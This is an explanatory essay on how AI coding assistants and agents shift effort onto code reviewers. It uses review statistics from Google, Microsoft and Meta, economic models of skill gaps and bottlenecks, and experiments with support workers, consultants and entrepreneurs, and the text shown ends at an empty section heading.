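# AI assistance, worker skill and the burden of code review

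## How code review works and what it costs

In code review, programmers read a colleague's proposed change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. The practice descends from code inspection, a formal procedure Michael Fagan set out in 1976, in which authors and reviewers went through the code together in one room. Most teams now review through an online tool, without a meeting, and each person reads when they have time. Since 2022, AI tools have made code much quicker to write, but someone still has to check it, so it is not obvious who benefits.

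Suppose a junior developer used to submit two changes a week and now submits five with an AI tool. The increase seems to narrow the skill gap, which is the difference in output or quality between stronger and weaker workers on the same task. But the senior colleague who reviews all the changes has three more to read each week, some of which the junior may not fully understand. AI may also save the senior time on reviewing and programming. The reviewer's net time is that saving minus the extra review time that colleagues' AI use causes, and it can be positive or negative.

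*Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 technical staff at the bank BNY Mellon, some of whom described ways AI can add to colleagues' work or reduce it. One said that junior developers' AI-assisted code optimised the wrong things, so others spent time fixing it. Two others said that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, could speed up a senior developer's reviews by summarising the changes. Eleven interviews are too few to show which effect is larger. The same problem arises in any office where one person checks another's work, but much of the evidence comes from software because programmers' tools record both the writing and the checking.

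### The path of a pull request

A developer usually works on a separate copy, or branch, of the team's code and saves changes there in small bundles called commits. When the work is ready, the developer submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others examine before it becomes part of the shared code. The pull request shows the old and new lines and the author's description, and reviewers comment on particular lines. Some companies have their own tools and terms (Meta, the owner of Facebook, calls a proposed change a "diff"), but the process is much the same.

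Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, traced that sequence at Google with interviews, a survey and the logs of about nine million changes from 2014 to 2016. The author writes the change, looks it over alongside the results of automatic checks, and sends it to one or more reviewers, who read it and comment. The author then replies or revises the code, which is the rework, and uploads a new version for the reviewers to look at again. Once the author has dealt with every comment, a reviewer approves the change, and the author can merge it into the shared code. Google's process was light. The median change touched 24 lines, fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer, and over 80% needed at most one round of rework.

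A pull request spends much of its time waiting. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) identifies two delays, one before the first response and one between acceptance and merging. No one has to be working on the change during either delay.

### Why teams review, and who does it

Much of what code reviewers do is upkeep, though the obvious purpose of review is to find defects. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft around 2012, and 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. Another 39% put code improvement first, meaning more readable and consistent code without dead code. They also sorted 570 review comments and found that only 14% concerned defects, most of them small logic errors, while 29% concerned code improvement. These counts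 are a poor guide to value, since one comment that stops a security hole may be worth more than a hundred about variable names.

Maintenance was the original purpose of code review at Google. An early employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced it chiefly to make developers write code that other developers could understand. Review also spreads knowledge, because the reviewer learns about someone else's part of the program and the author learns the team's habits. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) adds some functions that have little to do with inspection. A pull request groups changes for testing and merging, preserves the reasons for them, records who proposed and who approved them, and gives outsiders a way to contribute. An automatic defect finder would therefore replace only part of what a pull request does.

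Good reviewing depends on knowing the code. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. Google requires approval from an owner of the code. In open-source projects, where anyone may propose a change, the core contributors (the most active members) usually review changes from peripheral contributors. Reviewers are not always senior. Google's tool also brings in new team members, who have no history with the files yet. But familiarity takes time to acquire, so a few experienced people tend to do the harder reviews.

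Junior authors' code already took more work to review before AI. Google developers in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) gathers studies in which reviews finished sooner when the author was experienced and knew the project, the change was small and the reviewer's queue was short. An AI tool that helps a newcomer submit more and larger changes would tend to slow reviews on all of those counts, unless it also removes the faults that reviewers would have commented on.

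### Measuring the cost

Hours spent reviewing are the most direct measure of the burden, but few studies report them. Sadowski and colleagues estimated them from five weeks of logs in 2016, grouping a reviewer's actions on one change into sessions with no gap longer than ten minutes and adding up the sessions. Developers averaged 3.2 hours a week, with a median of 2.6. Estimates from memory run higher. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a self-reported figure of 6.4 hours a week from 2013 and remarks that managers rarely plan for this time. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, a 2026 survey by Newman, Bird and colleagues, the median respondent reported six to ten hours a week. These figures don't establish a rising trend, because logs miss some conversations away from the screen, people misjudge their own time, and the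 2026 survey went only to people who had recently posted comments on the company's code platform.

Elapsed time is much easier to measure because every pull request has timestamps. Review time usually means the time from submission to approval, including waiting, but researchers and companies measure it between different points. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* lists several definitions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company, uses two more, and Meta (2022) has its own.

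| Measure | Where it appears | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request latency | *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* | Pull request opens | Pull request closes |
| Time to merge | *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* | First commit on the branch | Merge |
| Total cycle time | He and colleagues | First commit | Merge or close |
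| Review lead | He and colleagues | First human review | Merge or close |
| Time In Review | Meta | Each time the change starts waiting for a reviewer | Each time a reviewer acts |

Review lead excludes the wait for the first reviewer, so it could fail to reflect a growing queue. Total cycle time includes the time spent writing the code, so faster writing could hide slower review.

None of these measures of elapsed time shows how much effort reviewers spend. Suppose a senior developer reviews pull requests for two hours every afternoon and spends half an hour on each. If the team submits four a day, each is reviewed the same day. If AI raises submissions to five a day and the senior still reviews for two hours, one more pull request is left waiting each day. After eight working days, eight are waiting, which is two days' worth of reviewing, so a new submission takes two working days longer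 to get through. Review time has risen, but the senior spends no more hours reviewing. The senior could instead cut each review to 24 minutes and finish all five each day. Hours and review time would then stay the same as before, but the reviews would be less careful.

Something like the first case may be under way at Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell, though it does not report hours spent reviewing. Elapsed time can also fall for reasons unrelated to effort. A review request at Meta may go to a whole team with no individual named, and *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) found that assigning it to one suitable expert cut time in review by 11.6% without worsening the other measures the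 company was tracking, probably because changes spent less time waiting. Reviewers may also speed up by approving changes they have barely read, and to guard against this Meta tracks what it calls Eyeball Time, the total time reviewers spend looking at a change.

Comments per change and rounds of rework are sometimes used to estimate effort, but both are ambiguous. A change may attract many comments because it is bad, because it is large, because its author is new, or because the reviewer takes care to teach. At Google, the average number of comments rose with the size of the change, to a peak of 12.5 for changes of about 1,250 lines. Software also now writes many of the comments. Review bots produced about half of them at the company that He and colleagues studied, so including them would badly overstate the human work.

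The share merged is the proportion of pull requests that teams accept. A high share can mean good code or careless approval, and a lack of comments does not prove that approval was careless. Treude and Baltes point out that some developers now review changes in a conversation with an AI tool, which leaves no comment on the pull request, so a researcher may count a reviewed change as unreviewed.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched developers who had adopted AI tools on GitHub, the largest site for shared code, with similar developers a year earlier. It estimates that one type of tool raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases, the packaged versions of a program, by only 20%. Counting only lines of code would therefore greatly overstate the gain in finished software. Releases are an imperfect measure of useful software, but they are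 counted after the code has been checked, unlike the junior developer's five pull requests a week.

### Assistants and agents

How much work the reviewer has depends partly on how the author used AI. A coding assistant suggests code or answers questions while a person writes. GitHub Copilot began as a coding assistant in 2022, completing lines as the developer typed and leaving the developer to accept or reject each suggestion. A coding agent carries out a whole programming task with little or no step-by-step direction. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a user can assign an agent a written task, and some agents then make a series of commits and work through their own pull request.

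Agents differ in how closely a person follows their work. Demirer and colleagues separate agents that write and edit alongside the developer in real time (the source of the 741% figure) from those that work alone until the task is done. When an agent works alone, the reviewer may be the first person to read the code. According to Treude and Baltes, GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Most results from 2021 to 2024 concern assistants, and applying them to agents is risky.

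Agents and assistants also leave different traces. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, could date a project's adoption of agents from its first agent-generated pull request. Code written with an assistant usually appears under the human author's name, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) acknowledges that sorting pull requests by account can miss the assistant's help. Some of the code counted as human in such comparisons is therefore partly written by AI.

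### What counts as skill

Studies of who gains from AI rank workers in at least four ways. One is past performance, such as a worker's output before the tool arrived. This is the closest of the measures to skill at the job itself, but it also reflects luck. People who did unusually badly in one period tend to do better in the next without any help, so studies that use past performance need a comparison group that did not get the tool.

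Years of experience are simpler to record. Chen and colleagues called developers with less than three years of experience early-career and those with more mid-career, while He and colleagues used job titles, from individual contributor up to principal and management. Education describes training that may have ended long before the current job. In open source, where employment records are missing, researchers often use activity in a project or on a site instead. Activity reflects spare time as much as ability, so a student may contribute more often than an expert with a demanding job elsewhere.

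Seniority and activity are different measures, so two findings that look contradictory can both be true. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects of AI among less active developers, while He and colleagues found similar gains at every level of seniority. The less active developers may include many veterans, since a developer with fifteen years of experience who joined the team last week has a senior title but little recorded activity. A percentage gain also looks bigger from a low base, as one extra commit doubles the output of someone who made one before. Familiarity with the particular code probably affects the burden of review more than job title, years of experience, time on the team or activity, but few studies of AI measure it.

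### Telling the tool's effect from the user's

People who adopt AI tools early are seldom typical. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were opening nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their coworkers before they started using the tools. If the researchers had simply compared users with non-users, they would have attributed that existing difference to AI.

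A randomised experiment avoids this by choosing at random who gets the tool, so that the people with it and the people without it are otherwise alike on average. If their work then differs by more than chance would explain, the tool caused the difference.

Difference-in-differences estimates an effect when people were not randomly assigned to groups. If developers who adopt AI go from 10 pull requests a month to 15 while non-adopters go from 6 to 8, the estimated effect is five minus two, or three a month. The estimate is right only if the adopters' output would otherwise also have grown by two a month. That assumption fails when a developer takes up AI just as a busy project begins.

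## What economic theory predicts about who gains and who pays

In the simplest economic model of AI at work, a worker delegates a task to the AI if the AI would do it better, and otherwise does it alone. The worker's gain is max(0, A − s), where A is the quality of the AI's work and s is the worker's own skill. Take three workers with skills of 40, 60 and 80 and an AI with a quality of 65. The weakest worker gains 25 points, the middle one gains 5 and the strongest gains nothing. The gap in the quality of their work between the strongest and the weakest shrinks from 40 points to 15.

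In this model, a stronger worker can never gain more than a weaker one. An AI that works at 90 would raise the work of all three to the same quality, a gain of 50 points for the weakest and 10 for the strongest. The prediction assumes that workers can tell when the AI's work is better than their own, and that the job is a single task the AI can do from start to finish. Both assumptions often fail in programming.

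### Catching the AI's errors

AI-written code can look right but be wrong, so its value depends partly on the skill of the person checking it. Suppose three workers produce code worth 40, 60 and 80 points on their own. An AI draft is worth 100 points, minus 60 if the worker misses the one serious error it contains, and the three workers catch that error 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. The weakest worker's drafts are then worth 100 − 0.9 × 60, or 46 points on average, a gain of 6 over working alone. The strongest worker gains 14. If a missed error takes off only 40 points, weaker workers gain more than stronger ones.

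| Worker's skill | Chance of catching the error | Average value, missed error costs 60 | Gain | Average value, missed error costs 40 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 46 | 6 | 64 | 24 |
| 60 | 50% | 70 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| 80 | 90% | 94 | 14 | 96 | 16 |

In this example, each extra point of skill raises the chance of catching the error by two percentage points. If a missed error reduces output by 60 points, that adds 1.2 points of output on average. An extra point of skill adds only one point without AI, so the gains from AI rise with skill. If a missed error reduces output by 40 points, the extra skill adds 0.8 points and the gains fall with skill. The same tool could therefore narrow the output gap between more and less skilled workers on a throwaway script and widen it on a payments system.

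If a missed error subtracted 80 points, the weakest worker would produce 28 with the AI and 40 without it. That worker may not realise the tool is doing harm, because noticing the damage takes skill the worker lacks. In a team, the damage may also not show up in the junior's own results, because a reviewer catches the error and spends time on it.

### Jobs with more than one task

Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, applied the delegation rule to jobs made of two tasks. In the simplest version of their model, a worker's output is the square root of the product of the two skills, so skill at one task adds more output when the worker is also good at the other. They let an AI take over one task and calculated how the difference in output between two workers changes as the AI improves. The result depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks, and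 on whether the AI has become better at its task than one worker or both.

Suppose the tasks are writing code and deciding what the code should do. A strong developer has a skill of 80 at both and a weak developer 40 at both, so their outputs are 80 and 40. An AI with a coding skill of 65 raises the weak developer's output to 51 and leaves the strong developer's at 80, which cuts the gap from 40 points to 29. With an AI at 80, the gap is 23. Beyond that point both developers delegate the coding, and better code raises output more for the developer who makes better decisions. With an AI at 160, they produce 113 and 80, and the gap widens to 33.

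That reversal appears when the gap is measured in points of output. In percentage terms, the strong developer is 41% ahead whether the AI works at 80 or at 160, so the gap stops narrowing but doesn't widen again. If the two tasks were harder to substitute for each other than this version assumes, the percentage gap would widen too. Two researchers with the same data could therefore disagree about the direction of the effect because one reports points and the other percentages.

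AI affects the gap between workers differently when they are good at different tasks. Suppose one developer codes at 90 and tests at 30, while a colleague codes at 30 and tests at 60. Their outputs are 52 and 42. An AI that tests at 50 helps only the more productive developer, raising that developer's output to 67 and widening the gap from 10 points to 25. An AI that codes at 45 helps only the colleague and closes the gap completely, and one that codes better than that puts the colleague ahead. Benzell and Myers point out that the two could swap places while the spread in output stayed the same, so an experiment should follow individuals.

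Their conditions for an AI that does one of the two tasks come to this:

| Workers' skills | What the AI does | Effect on the output gap as the AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| The same worker is better at both tasks | Either task | Narrows until the AI overtakes the stronger worker, then widens |
| Each worker is better at one task | The task at which the more productive worker is better | Narrows to zero, then reopens with the other worker ahead |
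| Each worker is better at one task | The task at which the more productive worker is worse | Widens once the AI overtakes that worker |

Where the same worker is better at both tasks, a wide gap in skill before the AI arrives also makes the later widening steeper.

It is hard to know which row applies to software teams. Benzell and Myers looked at the mathematics and verbal scores of 1,618 employed Americans on the SAT, a college entrance test, and found a correlation of 0.61. The correlation was weaker in the information sector, roughly 0.3 to 0.5, but it was not negative in any industry or occupation. However, SAT questions are very different from programming tasks, and hiring can change how skills are correlated within a company. If a company recruits people of similar overall productivity, those who are better at one task will tend to be worse at the other, since anyone better at both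 would be working somewhere that pays more. Benzell and Myers show that in an extreme version of this sorting, skills within a company are always negatively correlated, whatever their correlation in the population. An experiment within one team could therefore give the opposite result to an experiment across the whole occupation.

### What an experiment says about later AI

Benzell and Myers list ten experiments and natural experiments with AI tools, of which seven found that the gap narrowed and three that it widened. They attribute the narrowing to the same people tending to be good at all the tasks, and to the AI being better than the weakest workers but not yet better than the strongest. Their model predicts a narrowing under those conditions, but it also predicts that the gap will eventually widen if the AI does only one task. In a revised version of the paper, Benzell and Myers (2026)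 report that the gap first narrows and then widens in many of the cases they study.

A narrowing gap in an experiment with a 2023 AI model is therefore weak evidence about a 2026 one. Even the size of the narrowing is a poor guide, because in the economic model the narrowing slows well before it reverses. To say much about the next version, a researcher would need to know how good each participant was at each task and how the AI compared. The gap narrows fastest if the AI improves at every task together, and it would close if the AI became better than everyone at everything. Until then, the remaining differences come from what the AI cannot do.

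The model leaves out skill in using the AI, and Benzell and Myers acknowledge that including it would make the predictions less clear-cut. The model also holds jobs fixed, as the experiments do. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, objects that in most of the well-known experiments everyone does the same task. In real workplaces, Lichtinger argues, juniors and seniors do different tasks, and the juniors' are often more exposed to AI. An experiment that gives workers a tool also can't capture a company's decision to give the work to the AI and hire nobody. But Lichtinger notes that AI may also let more people into skilled occupations and so hold down the wages of those already there.

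Althoff and Reichardt (2026) try to account for such adjustments in a model of the whole economy, where workers choose occupations and learn on the job. They find that AI narrows wage inequality and raises average wages whether progress is slow or rapid, mainly because it simplifies tasks. This is compatible with the findings of Benzell and Myers, who compare the output of people in one unchanging job, because a widening gap in output at a company need not carry over to wages across the economy.

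An experiment in which a junior and a senior developer each solve the same programming problem with AI can show which of them speeds up more. But code review is one of the tasks that differ between juniors and seniors, and the experiment cannot measure how many more of the junior's changes the senior would have to read in normal work.

### The reviewer's hours

The time a reviewer spends on an author's work in a week is

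review hours = changes submitted × rounds per change × hours per round.

AI can affect all three. Suppose a junior programs for 30 hours a week. Before AI, the junior submits 5 changes, which average 1.5 rounds of review each. Each round takes a senior half an hour, so review takes 3.75 hours a week. The team merges 90% of the changes, or 4.5. With AI, the junior submits 7.5 changes in the same 30 hours. Each change now needs 2 rounds, and each round takes 0.6 hours because the changes are larger and less familiar, so review takes 9 hours a week. The team merges only 60% of the changes, which is again 4.5. The numbers are invented, but they show how a gain in output can disappear.

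| Per week | Before AI | With AI, 60% merged | With AI, 90% merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Rounds per change | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Hours per round | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Senior's review hours | 3.75 | 9 | 9 |
| Changes merged | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Team hours per merged change | 7.5 | 8.7 | 5.8 |

If 60% of changes are merged, the junior appears 50% more productive when measured by changes submitted, but the team merges as many changes as before and the senior loses more than five hours to review. Review hours rise to 2.4 times their old level because submissions rise by half, rounds per change by a third and hours per round by a fifth, and these increases multiply. The extra submissions alone would have raised review time only to about 5.6 hours.

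If the team still merges 90% of the changes, it comes out well ahead, with 6.75 merged changes a week and 5.8 hours of work behind each. It would break even at a merged share of about 69%. But the senior still spends 9 hours a week reviewing, and review time per merged change has risen from 50 minutes to 80, so the reviewer can be right to complain about the tool even if the company is right to welcome it. An hour of the senior's time is probably worth more than an hour of the junior's, but it would have to be worth about 4.4 times as much to cancel the team's gain.

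The senior breaks even on time if AI saves them 5.25 hours a week, either in reviewing or in their own programming. Halving the time per round to 0.3 hours would not be enough by itself, because 7.5 changes with 2 rounds each would still take 4.5 hours. Also cutting the rounds from 2 to 1 would reduce the total to 2.25 hours, which is less than before AI.

### Waiting in a queue

A senior who reviews for four such juniors would go from 15 hours of reviewing a week to 36, which leaves almost no time for anything else. More likely the senior would stop somewhere short of that and let changes wait. Queueing theory gives a rough idea of how fast the wait grows. In the simplest model there is one reviewer, and both the arrival of changes and the length of each review vary at random. The average time a change spends in the system, waiting and under review, is then

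1 / (capacity − arrivals).

A reviewer who can handle 10 reviews a day and receives 8 takes half a day on average to return each change. At 9 a day the average is a full day, so an eighth more work doubles the delay. At 9.5 it is two days, and at 10 the queue grows without limit. The delay rises this steeply because the work varies randomly. On slow days the reviewer runs out of changes to read, and a reviewer near full capacity has too little spare time to catch up after a busy day.

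Rework makes this worse, because a change that needs another round of review rejoins the queue. Eight reviews a day could come from about 5.3 changes averaging 1.5 rounds each. If AI pushes the average to 2 rounds, the same number of changes needs almost 11 reviews a day, which is more than the reviewer can handle. By the same formula, with 9 arrivals a day, a tool that raised the reviewer's capacity from 10 reviews a day to 11 would cut the delay from a day back to half a day.

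Delays are shorter in real queues than in this one. Reviewers take urgent changes first, pass some to colleagues and speed up when they fall behind, and authors with several changes awaiting review may hold off submitting another. But these habits also make reviews less careful or take up other people's time.

### Why more code brings so little more software

The same limit can hold back a whole team. A bottleneck is the step in a chain of work whose limited capacity holds back the output of the whole, and how much it matters depends on how well the other steps can make up for it. Economists often describe this with the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function:

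Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here Y is output, X is the input that AI helps to produce, such as code, and H is human input, such as review. The weight a sets how much X counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of code can compensate for scarce review. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and as it approaches zero, output depends entirely on the scarcer input.

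Demirer and colleagues apply this function to each stage of software production, from lines of code up to releases. They estimate σ at 0.25 from activity on GitHub, so ρ is −3. Suppose the two inputs have equal weights and both start at 1. If AI raises the AI-assisted input, X, by 180%, to 2.8, and human input stays the same, output rises by about 24%, to [0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24. If σ were 1, output would rise by 67%.

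More AI would hardly help, because the first term in the brackets is already close to zero. Even an infinite supply of X would raise output by only 26% in this example, compared with the current 24%. If the team also added 20% more review capacity, the gain would rise from 24% to 47%. This is why, as Demirer and colleagues show, a tool used late in the process can increase the output of finished software more than an equally powerful one used early: its benefit passes through fewer human stages. By this logic, a decent review tool might be worth more than an excellent code generator.

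The calculation holds human input fixed, which Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. In the fuller model, AI output contributes nothing until a person has reviewed it, and a separate parameter sets how much AI output a person can review in an hour. Better AI could raise that parameter by producing code that needs less checking, which would ease the bottleneck without anyone working longer.

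Companies can also change how often they check. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps. An AI can do several steps in a row, forming a chain, and a person checks only the final output, so adding a step adds no checking but makes an error more likely. If each step is right 90% of the time, a chain of three is right throughout only 73% of the time. Small improvements in the AI may therefore achieve little until it is reliable enough for a longer chain, when the best arrangement can change suddenly. The assumption that a longer chain is no harder to check seems doubtful for code, where larger changes take longer to review.

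### The author saves time and the reviewer spends it

One reason a team would let its reviewers become overloaded is that the person who decides how to use the AI doesn't bear the whole burden. The author keeps the time that AI saves in writing the code, while the reviewer supplies the time for checking it. Economists call a burden that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality.

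The junior in the earlier example submits 7.5 changes a week. If spending half an hour reading each change before submitting it removed one of the two rounds of review, the junior would spend an extra 3.75 hours a week and the senior would save 4.5. The team would gain, but a junior who considers only their own time would skip the reading and submit another change.

The conflict is usually milder than that. A round of review usually means rework for the author too, and if the rework takes the junior more than half an hour, reading the change first is in the junior's own interest. Authors also care what their colleagues think of them, and many review other people's code in return. A reviewer can refuse to look at careless work, which shifts some of the burden back to the author. The externality can also be positive, for example when an author uses AI to write tests and a clear description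 that the reviewer would otherwise not have had.

Who gains and who pays also depends on what managers reward. A company that counts submitted changes rewards authors for creating work for reviewers, while one that counts merged changes doesn't reward submissions that are rejected. Neither count includes the reviewer's hours. A company pays for both people's time, so it could in principle weigh the author's output against the reviewer's hours, but it would need to measure those hours, and few companies do. Open-source projects have a harder problem, because the author may be a stranger whom the project doesn't pay and cannot manage, and the reviewer is often a volunteer.

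### Experts and the problems that reach them

A senior reviewer is an expert on whom less experienced people depend. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, explained why organisations rely on such experts. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, so it makes sense for most workers to learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest to a few specialists. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, added workers of differing skill. They found that such hierarchies widen the gaps in knowledge and pay between more and less skilled workers, compared with everyone working alone.

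Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, brought AI into this framework. In their model each worker takes on one problem at a time, and a worker with knowledge z can solve a share z of them. The worker takes the rest to an expert, and each request uses up h units of the expert's time, whether or not the expert knows the answer. The number of workers n that one expert can support satisfies

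h × n × (1 − z) = 1.

If workers can solve 60% of their problems, they need an expert's help with the other 40%. If each request takes the expert a quarter of the time a worker spends on a problem, one expert can support 10 workers. If AI advice lets the workers solve 80%, requests fall by half and the expert can support 20. But if AI also lets each of the original 10 workers attempt twice as many problems, the expert's load returns to its original level. If they attempt three times as many, it rises to 50% above that level. AI relieves the expert only if the share of problems that need help falls by a larger factor than the number of problems grows.

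Code review only partly fits this model. Garicano's expert sees only the problems that workers can't solve, but a reviewer usually sees every change, so a more capable author shortens each review without eliminating it. Workers in the model also know when they are stuck. An author may not realize that plausible AI code is faulty, and so sends it to the reviewer as finished work instead of asking for help.

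In Ide and Talamàs's model, who gains from AI depends on whether it can work without a person and on how capable it is. An AI that only gives advice benefits the least knowledgeable workers most, because it answers questions they would have taken to an expert and doesn't compete with them for routine work. Ide and Talamàs give the original GitHub Copilot as an example. An AI that can also work by itself mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, though total output is higher than with an AI that only gives advice. If such an AI can solve about the same problems as an ordinary worker, the best experts switch from helping people to helping the AI, and the least knowledgeable have to compete with it while getting help from weaker experts. If it can solve the problems an expert can, the least knowledgeable benefit too, since they can ask it for help.

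These gains are in pay, because experts in the model always work full time. AI changes whom they help and what they earn, but doesn't free up their hours. Some experts support fewer workers than before, because an AI agent that knows less than their former assistants brings them more problems. The model also has no externality like the one between author and reviewer. Companies pay the market price for an expert's time and take it into account when they assign work, and the outcome maximises total output. This fairly describes a consulting firm that bills by the hour, but a developer who requests a code review pays nothing for the reviewer's time.

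*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) accounts for AI errors. In its model, when AI takes over workers' routine tasks, the company has a person check every result, and only someone who understands the task can see the mistakes. If checking takes 50% of the time needed to do the task by hand and redoing a faulty result takes 80%, the AI saves workers' time as long as its error rate is below 62.5%. At an error rate of 20%, tasks take on average 66% of the time they used to. The company then hires fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who can check the AI and need less help from experts. A junior who can't judge the agent-written code they submit lacks the knowledge to check it, so the reviewer has to do the checking.

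When AI assists workers instead of replacing their effort, the prediction is the opposite. The company can manage with less knowledgeable workers, who at first refer more problems to the experts. As AI improves, it handles enough of those problems that the demand on experts falls. Xu and colleagues find a similar turning point in all four arrangements they study: the number of workers per expert falls at first and rises later. They warn companies against cutting senior staff early, when they may be most needed to check work and handle exceptions.

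Two of those arrangements give the AI to the expert, either to answer workers' questions first or to speed up the expert's own replies. In the model, the company then lowers the knowledge it requires of new workers, because help takes less of the expert's time. Those workers ask for more help, which uses up some of the time the AI saves the expert.

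## Studies of office workers: do the weakest gain most?

Researchers could test these predictions early in a real workplace, customer support, because support companies already record how many problems each worker solves. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a business software company. The AI tool, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, followed each chat and suggested replies that the worker could send, edit or ignore. The company had few trainers and a limited budget, so it introduced the tool person by person, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Because workers got the tool at different times, the researchers could make a difference-in-differences comparison.

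The tool raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, but the effect depended heavily on skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers by their speed, the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction. The lowest fifth improved by 36%. The top fifth resolved no more issues than before, and their solution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Less experienced workers also gained more, even among workers of equal skill. People in their first month gained most, and those with over a year in the job gained nothing. New workers who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, while others took eight to ten months to reach that level.

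Output rose in every skill group after the tool arrived. If weak workers had simply been recovering from a bad spell, the best workers' output would have fallen. A greater worry is that managers chose who got the tool, and the people they chose were already resolving more issues. The estimated gain is 24% with controls only for date and location, but 15% after also allowing for differences between individuals and their time in the job. The first draft, from April 2023, put the average at 14%, which is still quoted. The later version doesn't explain the revision, which is too small to affect the conclusions.

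Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, paid 453 college-educated professionals to do writing tasks typical of their occupations and gave a random half of them ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, average time fell by 40% and quality rose by 18%. Here too, people who had scored lower at the start gained more, so the differences between workers shrank.

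*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them worked through 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Everyone first did a similar exercise without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to use it. Consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster, and graders scored their answers about 32% higher.

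The most often quoted figures from this experiment, which Lichtinger among others cites, are a 43% rise in quality for the lower half of consultants and 17% for the upper half. Each figure is the change from the same consultants' scores in the first exercise, not the difference from the group without AI. Luck in the first exercise and the use of percentages would both make the lower half's gain look larger relative to the upper half's. The weaker consultants probably did gain more, as weaker participants did in Noy and Zhang's experiment, but these figures likely exaggerate the difference.

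### When the advice is wrong or doesn't fit

The remaining 373 consultants did a task that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4. The consultants used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer. Without AI, 84% of consultants got it right, compared with 71% of those with AI and 60% of those with AI and instruction. The instruction may have made people trust the tool more, though the difference between the two AI groups could also be due to chance.

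Dell'Acqua and colleagues also had people grade how coherent and persuasive the recommendations were, without telling them the right answer. The AI users scored higher, even when their recommendation was wrong. A manager relying on these consultants would have received wrong advice about 35% of the time instead of 16%, and the wrong advice would have been harder to spot. The main results don't show whether weaker or stronger consultants lost more. The experiment used a single task, chosen because a 2023 model failed at it, so it shows what can happen when people use AI beyond its ability, but not how often they do.

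Otis and colleagues randomly gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. Imas and Shukla (2026) summarise an early draft of the study in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*. The adviser had no effect on average, but the stronger performers' revenue rose by about 15%, while the weaker performers did about 8% worse.

Explanations of this result have changed. According to Imas and Shukla, the early draft found that both groups got similar advice but the weaker entrepreneurs asked about harder, more open-ended problems. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts more emphasis on how entrepreneurs used the advice. In the chats and follow-up surveys, weaker performers tended to adopt generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which could reduce revenue or raise costs if the suggestions didn't suit the business. *Generative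 AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) reports the same tendency and adds that stronger performers were more likely to act on advice specific to their business. The text analysis was exploratory, so neither explanation is certain, but in both the outcome depends on the entrepreneur's judgement.

The support workers needed less of that judgement. Customers asked the questions, the tool suggested replies, and a bad reply usually became obvious within minutes. The entrepreneurs had to decide what to ask, which advice to take and how to apply it, and nobody checked their decisions before they took effect. Weak judgement harmed them more, much as in the earlier example where a missed error did a lot of damage.

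### A test across levels of education

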